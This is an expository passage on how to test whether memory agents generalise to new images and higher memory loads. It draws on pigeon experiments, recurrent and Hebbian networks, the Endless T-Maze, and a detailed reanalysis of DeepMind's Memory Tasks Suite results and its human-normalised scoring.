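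Lengthening a list raises several kinds of load at once. With 64 images instead of 8, the agent has more to hold, more time has passed since the early images, and more images have come in between. Varying these separately helps, because success with one kind of load is weak evidence of success with the others. For example, *ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) trained a transformer with an added external memory to imitate correct actions in a T-maze, where a cue at the start of a corridor indicates whether to turn left or right at the far end. The agent succeeded every time in corridors of up to a million steps, 100,000 times as many as its attention can cover at once. But it had only one left-or-right cue to keep, so the result doesn't show that it could remember many images, even over a short delay.

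### When the agent learns the training delay

If an agent trained with delays of 2 and 8 seconds, testing it at 5 seconds is interpolation and testing it at 16 seconds is extrapolation. The tasks in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* include held-out loads of both kinds. Testing at delays shorter than any in training is also useful, because forgetting can't explain a failure there.

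Pigeons trained with one memory delay do not transfer fully to others. Sargisson and White (2001), in *Generalization of Delayed Matching to Sample Following Training at Different Delays*, trained four groups of pigeons on delayed matching, each with a single delay of 0, 2, 4 or 6 seconds from the start. Groups with longer delays needed more sessions to reach the same accuracy. The experimenters then mixed in unrewarded trials with delays from 0 to 10 seconds. Each group was most accurate at the delay it had trained with and less accurate at shorter and longer ones. Forgetting alone would have made every group most accurate at 0 seconds and less accurate as the delay grew.

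After further training at 0 seconds, all the birds showed the usual steady decline. Sargisson and White concluded that an animal can learn to remember at a specific delay, and that this ability generalises to similar delays. Part of the usual decline may therefore reflect distance from the training delay rather than forgetting. In a follow-up, *Maintained generalization of delay-specific remembering* (2011), White and Sargisson made the correct choice depend on whether the delay was short or long. When they tested several delays, the pigeons' choices shifted in opposite directions for the two rules, much as they might with a visible feature such as colour.

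Recurrent networks can behave the same way. In *Meta-learning synaptic plasticity and memory addressing for continual familiarity detection*, Tyulmankov, Yang and Abbott (2022) trained an LSTM on a form of continuous recognition, using correct answers instead of reward. The items were random strings of +1 and −1, and a repeat always came a fixed number of steps, *R*, after the original. An LSTM trained on one stream of 500 items learned that stream but failed on new streams with the same *R*, so it had memorised its training data. When it was trained on a fresh stream each time, with *R* set to either 3 or 6, it did well on new streams with the same *R* but failed at other intervals. When the training streams mixed intervals of 3 and 6, it handled the intervals in between but did poorly outside that range.

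This failure reflects the training as much as the network. If every repeat comes three steps after the original, the rule "answer yes if this item matches the one three steps ago" earns the same reward as "answer yes if this item has appeared before". An LSTM that learned the narrower rule had solved the task it trained on. Training favours the broader rule only if the interval varies.

Tyulmankov and colleagues also built a network, HebbFF, that stores items by changing the strengths of its connections as it runs. Those changes fade by a constant factor λ at each step, so an item stored *k* steps ago keeps the same form, scaled by λ to the power *k*. With λ = 0.95, 36% of its strength is left after 20 steps. The network can use the same test for a match at any age, at least until the trace becomes too faint. In an LSTM, the stored form can change arbitrarily from step to step, and training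 at one interval only requires the form to be right at that interval.

HebbFF trained at a single interval also worked at all shorter intervals and at somewhat longer ones. One version trained at an interval of 5 was nearly perfect at that interval and still scored about 80% at 20. So an agent's success across delays may come from how its memory is built, with little learning of the rule.

The researchers trained the network on gradually longer intervals and defined its capacity as the longest interval at which its accuracy exceeded 99%. Doubling the number of changeable connections raised capacity by about 70%. This suggests a way to check why another agent fails at long delays. If a larger memory moves the point of failure to longer delays, limited capacity is a better explanation than a missing rule. However, the larger agent needs its own training and may learn a different strategy.

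### Separating a full memory from a missing rule

Psychologists have a simple formula for memory capacity in tasks that show several items at once. The agent sees *N* images in different positions. After a delay, a single image appears in one of those positions, and the agent must say whether it is the same one that was there before. The hit rate *H* is the share of unchanged images that the agent calls "same", and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of changed images that it calls "same".

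Nelson Cowan's version assumes that the agent holds *K* of the *N* images perfectly and knows nothing about the rest. The chance that it holds the one under test is *K*/*N*. If it does, it answers correctly whether or not the image has changed. If it doesn't, it guesses "same" with some probability *u*. This gives

*H* = *K*/*N* + (1 − *K*/*N*)*u*

*F* = (1 − *K*/*N*)*u*

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the guesses and leaves *H* − *F* = *K*/*N*, so

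*K* = *N*(*H* − *F*).

Suppose an agent has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 with four images, so *K* = 4 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 3.6. With eight images, the rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so *K* = 8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 4. If there are equal numbers of "same" and "different" trials, accuracy has fallen from 95% to 75%, but the agent holds about four images in both cases. The drop therefore gives no reason to think that it has lost the rule. An agent whose strategy broke down at eight images might instead have rates of 0.55 and 0.45, which would give a *K* of only 0.8.

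A steady *K* doesn't show that the agent has learned the rule, either, because an agent that compares images by loose similarity and can hold four in memory would give the same result if the images were easy to tell apart.

The estimate of *K* can never exceed *N*, so an agent with room for ten images will score at most 4 when tested with four, and its apparent capacity will grow as the experimenter adds more. The model also predicts perfect performance whenever all the images fit in memory, so it doesn't account for occasional lapses. In the example, if lapses make the agent guess at random on 10% of trials, both sets of rates fit a capacity of about 4.4. The formula also assumes that the agent has a specific position to check. In continuous recognition, a new image has no earlier counterpart, so an agent that holds some of the old images can't use one of them to rule out a repeat, and the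 second equation no longer holds.

Williams, Robinson and colleagues, in *You can’t “count” how many items people remember in visual working memory*, object to the assumption that each item is either perfectly stored or entirely lost. People's confidence ratings in their experiments fitted a model in which memories vary continuously in strength. If that model is right, *K* reflects both memory and people's willingness to give a particular answer. In two of their experiments, *K* rose by roughly 30% when people changed how readily they gave that answer, though the underlying memory signals hadn't changed.

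They recommend *d*′ instead, which converts both rates with the inverse of the normal distribution before subtracting. In the eight-image example, if the agent's threshold for answering "same" rises by one standard deviation, the rates fall to about 0.37 and 0.05. *K* drops from 4 to 2.6, but *d*′ stays at 1.35.

The two measures support different accounts of the original example. *K* stays near four, but *d*′ falls from 3.29 to 1.35, which would mean that each image has a weaker trace when there are eight. Which account is right matters a great deal for a theory of memory, but it matters less here because under either one the agent could be applying the same rule to less information.

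### Longer delays, more distractors and longer lists

Shetty and Kreiman varied several kinds of load in their working-memory model, which learned from correct answers instead of reward. A blank delay hardly reduced accuracy. With one sample to remember, accuracy was 92.5% with no delay and 94.2% after 256 units of model time, twice the longest delay in training. This is partly because, as in HebbFF, the stored associations fade evenly, which leaves the direction of the retrieved memory unchanged.

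When the wrong test image was new, the model did well with up to 16 distractors, although training had included at most four. But when the wrong test image was one of the distractors, the model sometimes mistook it for the sample, and strangely, it did so more often at the lower load. It accepted the distractor every time when there was only one, but 8.3% of the time when there were 16. At the lower load, then, it was treating a familiar image as a match, which tests with new images did not reveal. An experimenter who raises the number of distractors should include familiar wrong answers at every level.

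Another version of the task also required the model to name each distractor's category. It named about 80% of the categories correctly and still matched the sample well, but the share of trials with every answer correct fell from 76.4% with one distractor to 31.9% with eight and 9.7% with 16. Most of that decline occurs because longer trials have more answers to get right, even if no single answer gets harder. Sixteen independent answers, each with an 80% chance of being right, would all be right less than 3% of the time.

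Longer lists caused a real decline in continuous recognition performance. The table below shows results for lists in which the first image was the target and only the last image could repeat it. "Accuracy" weights repeats and new images equally. In the last column, blank time replaced all the images between the first and last.

| Images in list | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with blanks (%) |
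|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 15.3 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 11.1 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| 16 | 97.2 | 19.4 | 88.9 | 95.1 |
| 32 | 86.1 | 31.9 | 77.1 | 95.1 |
| 64 | 86.1 | 51.4 | 67.4 | 94.4 |

The blanks show that the passage of time alone didn't cause the decline. Training included lists of up to 32 images, and accuracy had already fallen to 77.1% by that length, so the decline wasn't purely a failure to extrapolate. Only the last row goes beyond the training range.

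As these lists grew, the target was also further back from the test. To remove that difference, Shetty and Kreiman compared lists of 16 and 64 images with zero, three or seven images between the target and the test. The lists were identical from the target onwards, but the longer one had 48 extra images before the target. The model still recognised 98–100% of the targets, but its false-alarm rate, the share of new images it took for old ones, rose from 22.2% to 52.3%.

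This control separates the target's age from the length of the history before it. Several explanations remain possible, because the extra images also add memory updates and change the state of the memory before the target arrives, and the 64-image list is longer than any in training. Still, a familiarity rule that combines an image's resemblance to everything in memory would produce this kind of error. A model that was mainly losing old images would have missed more repeats.

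The problem was worse when the model gave only one answer, at the end of the list, about whether any image had repeated. It based this answer on the highest recognition score in the list, adjusted for the number of images, so a single false match could make it wrongly report a repeat. The false alarm rate rose from 4.2% with four images to 91.7% with 64.

Some of these errors may come from the threshold for answering "yes" rather than from lost information. Shetty and Kreiman prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether object A or object B had appeared earlier, then tested the model on both objects. With up to 31 images before the test, the repeated object received a higher recognition score than the new one in 96.4% of comparisons. Measuring similarity directly in the memory raised this to 99.4%. The memory therefore still held enough information to tell old from new in nearly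 every case, and a threshold that suits short lists may be too lenient for long ones. Shetty and Kreiman caution that scoring old objects above new ones more often does not guarantee better yes/no answers.

Extra memory apparently helped, but storage limits can't explain every failure on long lists. Shetty and Kreiman trained a transformer whose memory grows with the list. It scored 83.3% on a broad set of recognition tests that included streams of 512 images, compared with 76.8% for the main model.

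Because false alarms become more likely as the load rises, the effects of new images and higher loads can also interact. Suppose each stored image has a 0.5% chance of falsely matching a test image when both come from the training collection, and a 2% chance when both come from an unfamiliar one. With one image in memory, the difference is too small to notice. With 50, the chance of at least one false match is 22% for the training collection and 64% for the unfamiliar one, if the matches are independent. An experimenter should therefore raise the load with training images first, then with new images, so that a drop in the combined test can be compared with results for training images at the same load and for new images at a low load.

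### When old information has to go

*Endless T-Maze*, an environment from *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tests whether agents trained by reward can update their memory. It joins T-mazes end to end. A cue at the start of each corridor shows which way to turn at the next junction and cancels the previous cue. The observations are three numbers, not images, so a weak image encoder can't explain a failure. Corridors all have the same length in the fixed regime, while in the uniform regime each length is drawn at random between 1 and the maximum.

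The table gives success rates for a maximum length of 5, where success means getting through the whole maze. Each agent was tested in the same settings it trained on, so the scores don't measure transfer. FFM and SHM have structured memories. FFM's traces decay over time, while SHM learns which parts of its memory to strengthen or weaken. GTrXL is a transformer.

| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
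|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Fixed, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Fixed, 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Uniform, 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Uniform, 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Uniform, 5 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Uniform, 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

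Random turns would succeed half the time with one corridor, about 3% of the time with five and 0.1% of the time with ten. The same success rate is therefore further above chance in the rows with more corridors.

FFM did much better when the delay was predictable. It scored perfectly in every fixed maze here, but only 0.43 with three uniform corridors and almost zero with five. In a fixed maze, an agent can learn when the turn will come, much as the pigeons learned their training delay. The LSTM didn't need a predictable delay. With a maximum length of 10, it did better in uniform mazes of five and ten corridors (1.00 in both) than in fixed ones (0.69 and 0.83), though the fixed scores varied a lot between training runs.

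A memory limit probably doesn't explain GTrXL's low scores. Its context was longer than the one-corridor episode, so the cue was still available to it, yet it did no better than the agent without memory. It also scored 0.04 with five fixed corridors and 0.61 with ten, which a memory limit would not easily explain. The paper suggests that training was unstable because rewards were rare. The memoryless agent's score of 0.26 in a single uniform corridor may reflect a similar problem, since turning at random at the junction should give about 0.5. The experimenter should check that the agent learned the easy version before attributing a failure at high load to memory.

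For the transfer tests, the paper counts any setting below the training value as interpolation, even if it is below the whole training range. LSTM agents trained on several uniform corridors had complete success at shorter lengths, whatever the number of corridors. Those trained on lengths up to 5 also had partial success at length 10. FFM agents trained in fixed mazes could handle both fewer and more corridors, but only while the corridors stayed fixed. SHM and GTrXL agents trained in fixed mazes could handle only fewer corridors. One GTrXL agent trained on three uniform corridors reached 0.38 with five, but the standard error was 0.21, so this is weak evidence of extrapolation.

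The paper attributes the LSTM's flexibility to its gates, which control what the network keeps and forgets. In a follow-up comparison, a recurrent network without gates transferred in only a few settings. A GRU, which has simpler gates than an LSTM, transferred to other numbers of corridors and, to a limited extent, to other lengths. The LSTM transferred best. This ordering fits the explanation, although the three networks also differ in other ways.

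The ranking doesn't hold on every task. In *Color-Cubes*, the paper's other environment, the agent moves around a grid and has to find a cube of a given colour after the colours have disappeared. With one cube and no updating, FFM, SHM and GTrXL all scored 1.00 and the LSTM scored 0.52. In the harder versions, three cubes could jump to new squares, so the agent had to remember several locations and update them separately, and every agent scored 0.00. These scores show that the task is hard for all of the agents, but not whether they lack the rule, the capacity or enough training.

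### Internal states the agent has never reached

A recurrent agent can also fail on long episodes because its hidden state drifts into a range it never reached in training. The hidden state may still encode the cue, and the agent may have learned the right rule, but the rest of the network wasn't trained on such states. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, call this the unexplored states hypothesis. They studied language models, so applying it to agents trained by reward is an extrapolation, though the mechanism doesn't depend on language.

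One of their models, Mamba-2, had trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). By position 8,192, the spread of values in its state had almost doubled. Longer training made the problem worse, and one version handled long sequences early in training but not later. If the same is true of agents, the checkpoint with the best training score may be a poor choice for a test with higher memory loads, as it was for new levels in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments.

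Buitrago Ruiz and Gu fixed this by training the models a little further, starting each sequence from the final state of a different sequence instead of from zero. After 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models that had trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens could handle sequences of 128,000.

An experimenter can use the method to diagnose why an agent fails on long episodes. The agent gets brief extra training on episodes of the original length that start from states saved late in other episodes. If it then succeeds on long episodes, its memory already had enough capacity, and unfamiliar states probably caused the failure. The extra training changes the agent's weights, so the experimenter needs to report separate scores for the original and retrained agents.

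In continuous recognition, an agent that carries its memory into a new trial has to treat images from earlier trials as new. Shetty and Kreiman's model learned to do this because its training included runs of four trials, some with the memory carried over. Later they gave it forty trials in a row without clearing its memory. With eight images per trial, it averaged 98.9% in both the first ten trials and the last ten, though it had seen some 300 images by the end. The model weakens its old memories at the start of each trial by an amount it learned in training, so its performance on the 64-image lists suffered from the number of images since the trial began, not the total it had processed.

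## DeepMind's Memory Tasks Suite as a worked case

Researchers at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) tested memory agents on new images and higher memory loads in two papers, published in 2018 and 2019. The 2019 paper has the most complete early design of this kind, and its appendix lists the raw rewards, which show a more complicated pattern than the averages.

In *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018) trained an agent called MERLIN on arbitrary visuomotor mapping, among other tasks. MERLIN learns to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, partly by trying to reconstruct the observation from the list, and stores the list in a searchable memory. The number of images it had to remember grew as it answered correctly, and it made almost no errors. The researchers then switched to synthetic images made of coloured shapes and letters.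 MERLIN performed well on these immediately, and its accuracy began to fall at higher memory loads than a human tester's did.

Wayne and colleagues concluded that MERLIN "learned the task structure largely independently of the image set". The test rules out a lookup table, and a shortcut based on the old images' textures is unlikely because the new images had different statistics. A similarity rule is still possible, because MERLIN retrieves memories by how closely they match its query, and that could work on any images its encoder represents differently enough.

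### Thirteen tasks at four scales

Faulkner and colleagues standardized this kind of test in the Memory Tasks Suite. Four of its 13 tasks run in Psychlab: arbitrary visuomotor mapping, continuous recognition, change detection and the digit task, which they call What Then Where. In four Spot the Difference tasks, the agent walks through a corridor between two nearly identical rooms and has to find what changed. Four navigation tasks reward the agent for returning to a goal from random starting points. In the last task, transitive inference, the agent sees neighbouring pairs from a hidden ranking of objects, then has to pick the higher of two objects it has not seen paired.

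Every task has a scale, which is meant to set the memory load, and a set of stimuli, such as images or colours. Training episodes use the training stimuli and either a small or a large scale, with equal probability. The two test levels use held-out stimuli, one at a scale between small and large (interpolation) and the other at a scale beyond large (extrapolation). In transitive inference, for example, the agent trains on rankings of five and seven objects in ten colours, and the tests use rankings of six and eight objects in ten other colours.

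Training at two scales is a sensible precaution, since an agent trained on only one delay may learn that specific delay, as the pigeons did. Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2020), the release notes for the simulator that runs Psychlab, describes another precaution, a setting that lets users run levels reserved for evaluation. This should make it harder to train on those levels by accident.

These are the exact splits for the Psychlab tasks. The first two use the same split.

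| | Visuomotor mapping and continuous recognition | Change detection | What Then Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the scale | Trials per episode | Delay | Delay |
| Small (training) | 50 | 2, 4, 8 | 4, 8 |
| Large (training) | 50 | 64, 128 | 32, 128 |
| Interpolation (test) | 40 | 16, 32 | 16, 64 |
| Extrapolation (test) | 75 | 130, 150, 200, 250 | 132, 156, 200, 256 |
| Training stimuli | Images with even ID numbers | Amethyst, caramel, honeydew, jade, mallow | Digits 0 to 4 |
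| Held-out stimuli | Images with odd ID numbers | Yellow, lime, pink, sky, violet | Digits 5 to 9 |

In the first column, small and large are both 50 trials, but the level that should lie between them has 40. Faulkner and colleagues give the same figures in another version of the paper, and the rewards suggest that the figures are accurate. Each correct trial earns 1, and four of the agents averaged exactly 50.00 on visuomotor mapping in training, as did the human testers, which is what one would expect if every training episode had 50 trials. So these two tasks had only one training scale, and their "interpolation" level is slightly easier on memory than training was. This accidentally makes it close to a pure test of new images.

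The paper gives the delays in seconds, but the unit is probably frames. A change-detection episode lasts at most 300 seconds, so no more than two trials with delays of 130 seconds or longer would fit, yet people averaged 46.8 correct trials at that level. The team's project website, *Memory Tasks Suite* (Fortunato, Tan and colleagues), describes the corridor delay in Spot the Difference as a number of frames, although the paper gives that in seconds too. Wayne and colleagues ran the same simulator at 60 frames per second. At that rate, the longest delay in change detection would require an agent to remember a colour for about four seconds, not four minutes, and 50 trials would fit easily.

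### The agent and its simpler versions

The full agent, called the Memory Recall Agent, combines an encoder and an LSTM with an episodic memory, which stores the encoded image and the LSTM's state at every step. The agent forms a query from what it currently sees and the LSTM's previous state, retrieves the ten closest entries, and averages them, giving closer entries more weight. In the Psychlab tasks, the memory holds 1,024 steps before overwriting the oldest, and the agent wipes it at the end of each episode.

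Two features affect only training. Contrastive predictive coding trains the agent not only to earn reward but also to distinguish the encoded image that comes a few steps later from those at other moments in the episode. "Jumpy backpropagation" sends the learning signal from the moment of retrieval to the stored entry, skipping the steps in between.

Faulkner and colleagues also trained versions without some of these parts, which helps show why the episodic memory matters. The two most useful here are the LSTM with neither the episodic memory nor the extra goal, and a network with no memory at all. They trained each version with three seeds.

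### What the agents scored

Each cell below gives the average reward per episode for training, interpolation and extrapolation, in that order. People did the same tasks on the same virtual monitor. Google DeepMind's *Open-sourcing Psychlab* explains that this keeps experimental differences between people and agents small. The human averages come from only five episodes per level.

| Task | Full agent | LSTM only | No memory | People |
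|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visuomotor mapping | 50.00 / 39.99 / 74.32 | 33.35 / 27.20 / 32.34 | 25.90 / 19.37 / 35.74 | 50.00 / 40.00 / 75.00 |
| Continuous recognition | 49.92 / 39.83 / 72.52 | 27.11 / 20.92 / 37.28 | 26.90 / 20.62 / 38.45 | 49.40 / 39.40 / 74.20 |
| Change detection | 49.14 / 42.24 / 43.00 | 26.39 / 25.24 / 25.37 | 26.40 / 24.17 / 24.73 | 47.60 / 48.80 / 46.80 |
| What Then Where | 24.22 / 23.10 / 15.54 | 37.18 / 25.06 / 17.51 | 12.71 / 12.19 / 8.39 | 50.00 / 50.00 / 49.60 |

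For each seed, the training figure is the highest rolling average reached during training, and the test figures are from the point when training reached that peak. A lucky streak can raise the training figure without raising the test figures, so very small gaps between the two mean little.

On visuomotor mapping, the full agent got at least 99% of trials right at every level. This is strong evidence against a lookup table but much weaker evidence against a similarity rule, because images with odd and even ID numbers come from the same collection, which makes this the mildest kind of novelty.

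The LSTM did worse even in training, with 67% correct. On new images it got 68% at 40 trials but only 43% at 75, where it earned slightly less in total than it had from 50 trials in training. Forgetting can't fully explain this, because even an LSTM that had forgotten every image should have been able to keep up with an agent that has no memory. That agent can still earn rewards because the screen shows the right direction the first time each image appears. Going from 40 trials to 75, it earned 16 more rewards, while the LSTM earned only 5 more. One possibility is that the LSTM's hidden state drifted outside the range it had reached in training, as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu saw in language models. It may also have run out of time. Scores for each trial in the sequence would help to settle this, but the paper gives only episode totals.

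In continuous recognition, the LSTM scored 54%, 52% and 50%, no better than the agent with no memory. It had hardly learned the task, so the small drop in its score is not evidence of transfer. A small generalisation gap is informative only when the training score is well above what an agent can get without memory. The paper's results for this task also probably contain a copying error, because two agents, one with an LSTM and one without, have identical scores and standard errors at all three levels.

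In change detection, the full agent's drop in score is more likely due to the new colours than to the delays, especially as it had trained on only five colours. If its episodes had 50 trials, as the scores suggest, it went from 98% in training to 84% at interpolation and 86% at extrapolation. The two test levels use the same new colours but very different delays, and the score was no lower with the longer delays. People didn't do worse with the new colours at interpolation, so these are probably not much harder to tell apart, at least for a person.

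What Then Where was the only task in the suite on which the plain LSTM beat every other version. The LSTM's score fell from 37.18 in training to 25.06 at interpolation and 17.51 at extrapolation, while people stayed at about 50. The second drop may not involve any extra forgetting over the longer delays, because the agent with no memory lost a similar share of its reward between the two test levels (31%, against 30% for the LSTM). The memoryless agent chooses among four positions, so guessing should earn it about 12.5 in 50 trials. It earned about that in training and at interpolation, but only 8.39 at extrapolation. Forgetting can't explain that drop, so some other difference must have reduced its reward. Perhaps the agents completed fewer trials when delays took up more of the episode.

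Its first fall, from 37.18 to 25.06, is different because the memoryless agent's score hardly changed. The new digits are the most obvious possible cause. The agent had trained on only five kinds of digit, and it could have learned a separate code for each one instead of a general way to compare shapes. The delays also changed, from 4, 8, 32 and 128 to 16 and 64. These lie inside the training range, but an agent tuned to particular delays could still do worse on them.

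On a scale where 0 is an agent acting at random and 100 is human performance, the full agent averaged 92.9 in training, 56.2 at interpolation and 52.6 at extrapolation across all 13 tasks. The LSTM averaged 73.0, 40.2 and 35.6. For both, nearly all of the drop came between training and interpolation, which could suggest that new stimuli are the main problem and higher loads add little.

The average mixes very different kinds of "stimulus", though. In the navigation tasks, the stimulus is the part of the map where the goal can appear. In Invisible Goal With Buildings, for example, the training goals were in the northwest and southeast quadrants and the test goals were in the other two. The full agent scored 30.51 in training, where people scored 17.37, but only 2.39 at interpolation, where people scored 12.40. It had probably learned which quadrants to search. Exposing that shortcut is useful,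 but it doesn't show whether an agent depends on its training images.

The averages are also hard to reproduce, so the raw rewards are a better guide. Applying the paper's formula to its raw training rewards gives about 129 for the full agent, or about 88 if each task's score is capped at 100, and neither is close to the reported 92.9.

### Why a drop has no single cause

The design's main weakness is that both test levels change the stimuli and the scale together. This matters little when an agent passes. The full agent scored 74.32 out of 75 on visuomotor mapping with new images and a higher load, so it could evidently handle both. When the score drops, the cause could be the images, the load, or a problem that appears only when the two are combined.

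For change detection and What Then Where, the memoryless agent and the comparison between test levels narrow the possible explanations somewhat. They help less with Spot the Difference: Multi-Object, where each room has several objects and one changes colour. Rooms had two, three, five or six objects in training, four at interpolation and seven at extrapolation, and both tests used new colours. The full agent's success rate was 0.69 in training, 0.27 at interpolation and 0.10 at extrapolation, while people scored 1.00 throughout. The drop from interpolation to extrapolation shows that more objects lower the agent's success rate when the colours are new. But without a test of seven objects in the training colours, we can't tell whether the agent had reached the limit of its memory or was confusing colours it had never learned to tell apart.

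The suite doesn't test new stimuli at the training scales or training stimuli at new scales. Faulkner and colleagues left these tests out because they think they "lack a clear interpretation in terms of generalization". This seems backwards, because the most direct way to find out whether an agent depends on its training images is to test new images at a familiar load, and the most direct way to isolate the effect of load is to test familiar images at a higher one.

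### Crossing the images with the load

The experimenter can fix this problem with a crossed design, testing the same trained agents on every combination of old or new images with trained or higher memory load. All scores in this example are invented.

| | Trained load | Higher load |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 95% | 80% |
| New images | 92% | 60% |

A test in the style of the suite would report only the 95% and the 60%, a drop of 35 points. The other two cells show that new images lower the score by 3 points at the trained load, and that the higher load lowers it by 15 points with the training images. If the two effects added up, the last cell would be 95 − 3 − 15 = 77%. The agent scored 60%, which is 17 points lower. Statisticians call this extra drop an interaction.

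A similarity rule could produce this pattern, because its false matches on unfamiliar images build up as the load rises. If an agent had only reached its memory limit, its performance would more likely drop by a similar amount on both image sets, as long as the images within each set were equally easy to tell apart.

Because of the interaction, the share of the 35-point drop attributed to the new images depends on which change is made first. The images account for 3 points and the load for 32 if the images are changed first, but for 20 and 15 if the load is changed first. Reporting all four cells is better than dividing up the total.

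The size of the interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Percentage points treat a fall from 95% to 92% as small, although the error rate rises from 5% to 8%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for an accuracy *p*, give more weight to changes near 100%. Adding effects in log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds, which makes the calculation easy:

- With training images at the trained load, the odds of a correct answer are 95/5 = 19.
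- New images lower the odds to 92/8 = 11.5, so they multiply them by 11.5/19, or about 0.61.
- With training images at the higher load, the odds are 80/20 = 4.
- If new images have the same effect there, the odds become 4 × 11.5/19, or about 2.42, which is an accuracy of about 71%.

The agent's 60% is 11 points below the prediction made in log-odds, compared with 17 points below the one made in percentage points. There is an interaction on both scales here, but a different score could produce an interaction on only one of them. If the agent had scored 71% in the last cell, an experimenter working in percentage points would report an interaction of 6 points, and one working in log-odds would report none.

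Neither scale is correct for every agent, because the right one depends on how the agent's errors from the images and errors from the load combine. But if new images leave the score unchanged at the trained load and lower it by 20 points at the higher one, there is an interaction on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The experimenter should avoid a trained load so easy that every score is close to 100%, because a real effect of the images could then be too small to see.

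An interaction takes more data to measure than a simple drop because it combines the errors from four cells instead of two. With 1,000 independent trials per cell, the standard error of the 17-point interaction is about 2.3 points, and with 100 trials it is about 7.2. These figures include only trial-to-trial randomness, and agents trained from different seeds can differ much more. It is therefore best to calculate the interaction separately for each seed and look at the spread. The suite's three seeds would be too few for a good estimate. Testing existing agents in two more cells takes little compute, but each extra seed requires a new training run.

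Training half of the agents on each image set, as in the swapped design for image difficulty, would keep the experimenter from mistaking a difference in difficulty between the sets for an effect of novelty. Recording accuracy at each point in the episode would also help. The first 50 trials of a 75-trial episode fall within the episode length used in training, so the total score can obscure a collapse in accuracy near the end.

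### What later benchmarks kept

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* keeps the suite's distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. It improves on the suite by varying corridor length and the number of cues separately and by using ten training runs instead of three. Unlike the suite, its T-maze has no images to hold out, and the paper compares agents only with each other, not with people. A drop in performance is therefore easier to attribute to load, but the tests can't show whether an agent depends on its training images.

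Memory Maze, a set of randomised 3D mazes in several sizes, also compares agents with people. It can report the true positions of the agent and its targets, so researchers can check whether the agent's memory contains them. MiniHack's Memento task has short-corridor and long-corridor versions. The agent sees a sleeping monster at the start, and the type of monster indicates which path to take at the far end. An experimenter could train an agent on the short corridor and test it on the long one, but this would change only the memory load, not the images.

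DeepMind later released something very close to a crossed design, but only for one maze task. Its December 2020 notes list eight levels of that task. Judging by their names, these are a training version and a held-out version at each of the four scales. For visuomotor mapping, continuous recognition and change detection, the notes list only the original training level and two test levels each. They list no extrapolation level for What Then Where.

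## Scoring the agent and comparing it with people

Tasks differ in how much reward they offer, so researchers usually rescale an agent's reward before they compare tasks or average over them. A common scale uses people as the reference:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − floor) / (human − floor)

An agent scores 0 if it earns as much as the floor and 100 if it matches people. The experimenter chooses both ends of this scale, and the choice can change the conclusion of a transfer test.

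### What counts as zero

In the Memory Tasks Suite, Faulkner and colleagues used the score of an agent that acts at random as the lower baseline. In change detection, this agent earned 0.00 per episode, even though guessing "same" or "different" should be right half the time. It probably scored this low because random movements rarely complete a trial. To start a Psychlab trial, the agent must look at a red cross in the middle of the screen, and it earns a reward only if it then turns to the correct answer.

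The network with no memory learned to use the screen and then guessed, scoring about 25 out of 50. On a scale where the random agent scores 0 and a person scores 100, it scores between 50 and 55. It therefore appears to be about half as good as a person at a memory task, although it can't remember anything.

The table below gives human-normalised scores for training, interpolation and extrapolation. The middle column uses the published formula. The right-hand column shows scores recalculated from the same rewards, with the memoryless network's reward as the zero point.

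| Agent | Random floor | Memoryless floor |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 103 / 87 / 92 | 107 / 73 / 83 |
| LSTM only | 55 / 52 / 54 | 0 / 4 / 3 |
| No memory | 55 / 50 / 53 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

With the new floor, the full agent's drop between training and interpolation roughly doubles. The change matters even more for the LSTM, which seems to keep nearly all of its ability on new colours in the middle column but has almost none, even in training, in the right-hand column.

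The experimenter should measure the memoryless floor separately at each level, because the reward an agent can earn without memory varies between levels. In visuomotor mapping, that reward rises with the number of trials. The LSTM's extrapolation score on this task is 43 when calculated with the random floor and −9 when calculated with the memoryless floor.

The agent's score can also mislead because it depends on how well people did. In change detection, the full agent's score recovers from 87 at interpolation to 92 at extrapolation, mostly because people's average reward fell from 48.80 to 46.80. The agent's own reward rose only from 42.24 to 43.00. If people had averaged 48.80 both times, the agent's score would have gone from 87 to 88.

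Raising the floor brings it closer to the human average, so errors in that average have a larger effect on the normalised scores. At extrapolation, the human average has a standard error of 1.07. Moving it by one standard error changes the full agent's score by about 2 points with the random floor and about 4 with the memoryless one. A report should therefore include the raw rewards, the floor and the human average next to the normalised scores.

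Leibo and colleagues recommend a different score, borrowed from the study of perception. The experimenter varies the difficulty of the task and finds the threshold, the level at which accuracy crosses a set value such as 75%. The threshold is easier to use than an average reward because it is in the units of the task. For a memory agent, it could be the largest number of images the agent can remember with that accuracy. A threshold of 12 for training images and 7 for new ones (invented figures) would describe a failure of transfer without any human data.

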